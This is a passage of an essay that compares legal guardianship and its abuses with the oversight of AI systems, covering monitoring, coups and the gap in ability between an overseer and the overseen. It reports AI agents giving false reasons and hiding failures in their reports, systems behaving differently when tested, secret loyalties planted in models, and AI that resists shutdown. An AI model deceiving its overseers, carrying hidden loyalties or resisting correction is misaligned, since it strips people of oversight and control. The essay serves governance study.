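Paul owes loyalty to only one person. A professional guardian with forty wards may neglect one while visiting another, but moving one to a different care home does not move the other thirty-nine. A developer's decision often applies to all its users at once, and may help some at the expense of others.

A hypothetical assistant with ten million users can hold any payment to a new recipient for a day. Over a year, the delays save 10,000 people from scams that would have cost them $2,000 each, or $20 million in all, but they also hold up three million honest payments. The delays look worthwhile if each held-up honest payment causes $5 worth of trouble, or $15 million in total, but not if each causes $10 worth, or $30 million in total. Even when the savings outweigh the trouble, most of the people whose honest payments are delayed gain nothing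 that year.

Letting users choose whether to keep the delay would remove much of the conflict, though some of those most at risk would switch it off. Trust law requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially, but that does not settle how much inconvenience to one person is justified to prevent a scam against another. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

Good monitoring also costs less per person when there are many users. A $400 audit of a conservator's account protects one ward. An examination of the assistant could cost $2 million and still come to only 20 cents a user, and a single correction would reach all of them. A developer's mistake would spread just as fast, so there is more reason to pay for the examination before a change goes live.

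### Can better records make up for weaker supervision?

A court usually learns about Paul's visits from Paul, whereas software can record every decision as it happens. A monitor can also repeat software's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person. For example, the monitor could give the shopping assistant the same request a thousand times with a commission attached to one seller and a thousand times without it. If the assistant recommends that seller in 55% of the first set and 30% of the second, the monitor has strong evidence that the commission affects the advice. No interview with Paul could show as clearly why he chose a care agency. The ability to repeat decisions this way may be the greatest advantage that monitors of AI have over probate courts.

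Still, a record of an AI system's actions does not reliably show the reasons for them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which AI agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or wrote reports that hid failures. They recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log. A system may also behave differently when tested, so the monitor should compare her test results with a sample of real decisions. The software's log also will not include the meeting at which managers decided to favour certain sellers.

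### What if the court serves the guardians?

Some AI controllers have no court that can replace them the way Ruth's judge can replace Paul. But a court offers little protection if it depends on the people it supervises. *The Political Economy of Conservatorship* (Harris, 2024) shows how guardianship helped transfer Native Americans' wealth to other people while judges presided.

In 1887 the General Allotment Act began to split tribes' common land into individual parcels, with 160 acres for the head of a family. The federal government kept legal title as trustee, on the theory that the new owners were not yet competent to manage the land. In 1907 Congress allowed some members of the Five Tribes (which include the Cherokee and the Choctaw) to sell their land. Within a year it had given Oklahoma's county courts jurisdiction over the tribes' land. Harris cites a 1924 report by campaigners, which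 estimated that 90% of the 64,000 people with an interest in that land sold it, mostly to white buyers and for less than it was worth.

When someone's land turned out to contain oil, a local man could ask the court to declare the owner incompetent and appoint him as guardian. Children with valuable land were frequent targets. Until 1913, Oklahoma set no limit on how many wards one guardian could have. Probate judges faced election every two years and needed the guardians' votes, and local lawyers and shopkeepers needed the guardians' business. Guardians lent wards' money to friends, and some bought cars and resold them to Osage wards at five times the price.

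In *Shelby v. Farve* (1912), two Choctaw sisters had inherited land with asphalt deposits, reputedly worth about $40,000. One of them, Marcelene Farve, was about to sell her interest for $450. The trial judge refused to appoint a guardian, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court overruled him. Its evidence included an exchange in which a lawyer pressed her sister Stella, who had never been to school, to say how many five-dollar bills make a hundred dollars.

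A guardian may have saved the sisters from a terrible sale, and Harris acknowledges that the case seems at first to count against her argument. But she objects that the court treated an attempt to cheat the sisters as proof of their incapacity. Today a judge could use a protective arrangement to block the sale and leave the sisters in charge of everything else.

Guardians caused only some of the losses, because Congress had also lifted restrictions that had kept buyers out. Even so, the history shows that a monitor who reads one file at a time can miss a large transfer of wealth. Each case might include a petition, a hearing and a judge's signature, and the transfer becomes visible only when somebody adds up who lost land and who gained it. Harris warns that access to a court can hide this kind of harm, and asks whether reform can rescue guardianship at all.

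An agency's AI could produce the same pattern. Suppose its software decides which benefit recipients cannot manage their money and sends their payments to firms that charge a fee. Suppose also that it takes control of their money away from 3% of recipients in one county and 12% on a nearby reservation, and that the same two firms collect most of the fees. The monitor should keep investigating even if every file contains a doctor's form. She needs to know where the money went, who wrote the test of competence and whether the firms have any influence over her job.

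### What if the controller also commands the enforcers?

An order removing Paul works because other people carry it out. The bank stops accepting his signature, and a sheriff can make him leave the house. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) similarly argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and that their ability to refuse limits what he can do. AI that could replace them would remove that limit.

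They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. A leader might replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey him alone. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Someone inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into a system before the government bought it. If a chief executive told the company's AI to plant such a loyalty in the next generation of models, it could spread without any employee knowing. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

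Guardianship offers little evidence about a controller whose AI systems ran the police and who could therefore ignore a removal order. Donna Bogdanovich kept control of a client's money while in jail, but only because nobody with authority had taken it from her. Davidson and colleagues describe a danger rather than past events, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They do explain why a right to remove someone may be worthless if the means of enforcing it are set up too late.

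AI might also be a safeguard if it refuses abusive orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or bypass security. A model that refuses reliably may be better protection than a frightened clerk. But if someone removes the rule, every copy of that model may obey, whereas a general who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to persuade many separate people.

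They therefore propose several barriers. Security measures should stop even senior executives from accessing a model that lacks safeguards. Auditors should examine training data and code for secret loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but could not remove others, such as government oversight, alone.

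A right to refuse also needs limits. The assistant protects the father if it refuses his daughter's order to block his nurse, but if it refuses her order to shut down, he has a new overseer whom nobody can remove. A bank is a better model because it can decline a suspicious payment and report it without taking over the customer's account.

### What if nobody can judge the overseer?

So far the monitor has been able to recognise abuse, even if she lacked the time or power to stop it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens when she cannot. He argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding.

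Supervision can survive a modest gap in knowledge, as it does with central banks. A central bank's economists know more than most legislators, but legislators with expert staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head and eventually appoint someone else. These checks work separately, so if the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still replace its leadership.

Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited public task. It tries to do its job, and people can legally suspend or dissolve it. He concludes that its legitimacy, its accountability and the public's power to contest its decisions would still fail together, because all three depend on someone being able to judge what it did.

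Suppose three checks each catch 60% of abuses. If they work independently, only 6.4% of abuses escape all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all depend on the same understanding, and so miss the same abuses, 40% escape, and adding a fourth check of that sort would not lower the figure.

Correction fails for a separate reason. To correct an AI capable enough to resist being shut down, people need it to be either willing to accept shutdown or unable to prevent it. Rost says that relying on its willingness assumes developers have already solved how to give AI the right goals, and that nobody has shown that a system so capable can be kept from preventing shutdown. He leaves open whether such an AI might accept correction because its own reasoning favoured keeping people's trust. People also need to understand the system, since someone may have an off switch and not know when to use it.

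Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. By this definition, even if Paul is a good son, Ruth is not free unless she has effective ways to challenge him. By the same reasoning, even a wholly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who could not tell when its interference was arbitrary. The usual remedy is to redesign the institution, but here the domination comes from the gap in ability between the governor and the people it governs. Rost thinks this calls for new political theory.

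Rost also uses the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who criticised "guardianship" in an older sense, the rule of those who supposedly know best. Dahl argued that no group could realistically have the knowledge and virtue such rulers would need, and that none had ever shown it. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge, so Rost says the case against guardianship would need a deeper basis, such as the principle that expertise does not give anyone a right to command. But Dahl's doubt about virtue would still apply to the people who control the AI. They might use it to profit from a benefits system, for example, even if it knew best how to run one.

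One can object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. The reply is fair up to a point, but he chose the criteria from what people already expect of bodies like central banks, so central banks unsurprisingly do fairly well.

A large gap in ability between overseer and overseen is normal in guardianship. Ruth cannot audit Paul, so the court sends someone who can read a bank statement as well as he can. That remedy fails only when no outsider can match the overseer, which may be the real difficulty with powerful AI. Whether an outsider can do so depends on the task. A nurse can see that a man who cannot dress himself has lost his home care, however clever the software that cut it. But perhaps no one can judge whether an AI's thirty-year economic plan was the best available. Rost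 suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess the results.

He also distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, with warnings about its limits, although the developer kept its method secret. The score came from a simple statistical model, so a law requiring disclosure could have solved that problem. A controller should not be able to claim that a system is beyond human understanding when its method is only being kept secret.

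### Can monitors lose the ability to monitor?

The gap can also widen because people get worse at checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. When an agent keeps asking for approval, the person stops reading each request closely. She also does less of the task herself, so she is badly prepared to recognise a rare and serious error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

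Training might make the problem worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes, the next version may learn to write smooth, confident summaries that tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. They also cite studies of people who accepted wrong suggestions from AI and of programmers who felt distant from code they had to review, along with early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these studies followed the same official monitors over several years, but approval without attention is familiar from probate courts, where the San Diego judge who handled up to 100 cases a day missed things without using AI.

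A supervisor can measure the decline by planting known errors. Suppose she adds 20 wrong cuts in home care to a reviewer's files, and he catches 16. If he catches only 9 of another 20 six months later, he may need a rest, more training or fewer files. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's, and regularly do some of the work unaided. People who benefit from an approval should not grant it. Reviewers may dislike the extra effort these measures require, and tracking their performance is a form of workplace surveillance.

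### Could monitors close the gap with AI of their own?

AI tools could probably help most where courts have lacked staff. Auditing every Minnesota account every year would take roughly 28 auditors. If software could do 80% of that work by matching each payment with bank records and invoices, five or six auditors would be enough, fewer than the state had in 2016. This matching would immediately reveal Paul's monthly transfers to himself.

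Tools can also help a monitor check a system more capable than she is, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. She may be unable to design the cheapest insurance package for a family, but she can confirm its price and what it covers. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models. But what they can't oversee may include the most important decisions.

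The monitor's AI must not share the weaknesses of the system it checks. If a controller's software makes 1,000 wrong decisions, an independent tool that catches 90% of them misses 100. If the tool comes from the same model and has the same blind spot for half of the errors, it misses those 500 and a tenth of the rest, for a total of 550. A secret loyalty could be worse, since whoever planted it in the first system might have planted it in the monitor's tool too.

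Using a different supplier reduces this risk, but the other supplier's AI may be less capable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. A regulator who has only last year's public model would struggle to check a company that is privately using a stronger one.

Someone also has to judge the monitor's AI. Planted errors can test it, as they test human reviewers, but only for abuses that someone has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but say they are not enough. People can accept an AI's explanation as carelessly as they accepted the original decision, and no tool can reduce an exhausted reviewer's caseload.

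An AI auditor also cannot make anyone act. The Ventura County judge already knew that Grace Brown's conservator had spent money without prior approval, and auditors had already warned Minnesota's courts about the eleven living wards who never got a hearing. An AI auditor might have found the same problems within a day of the first payment, but each ward would still have needed a judge willing to review the case.
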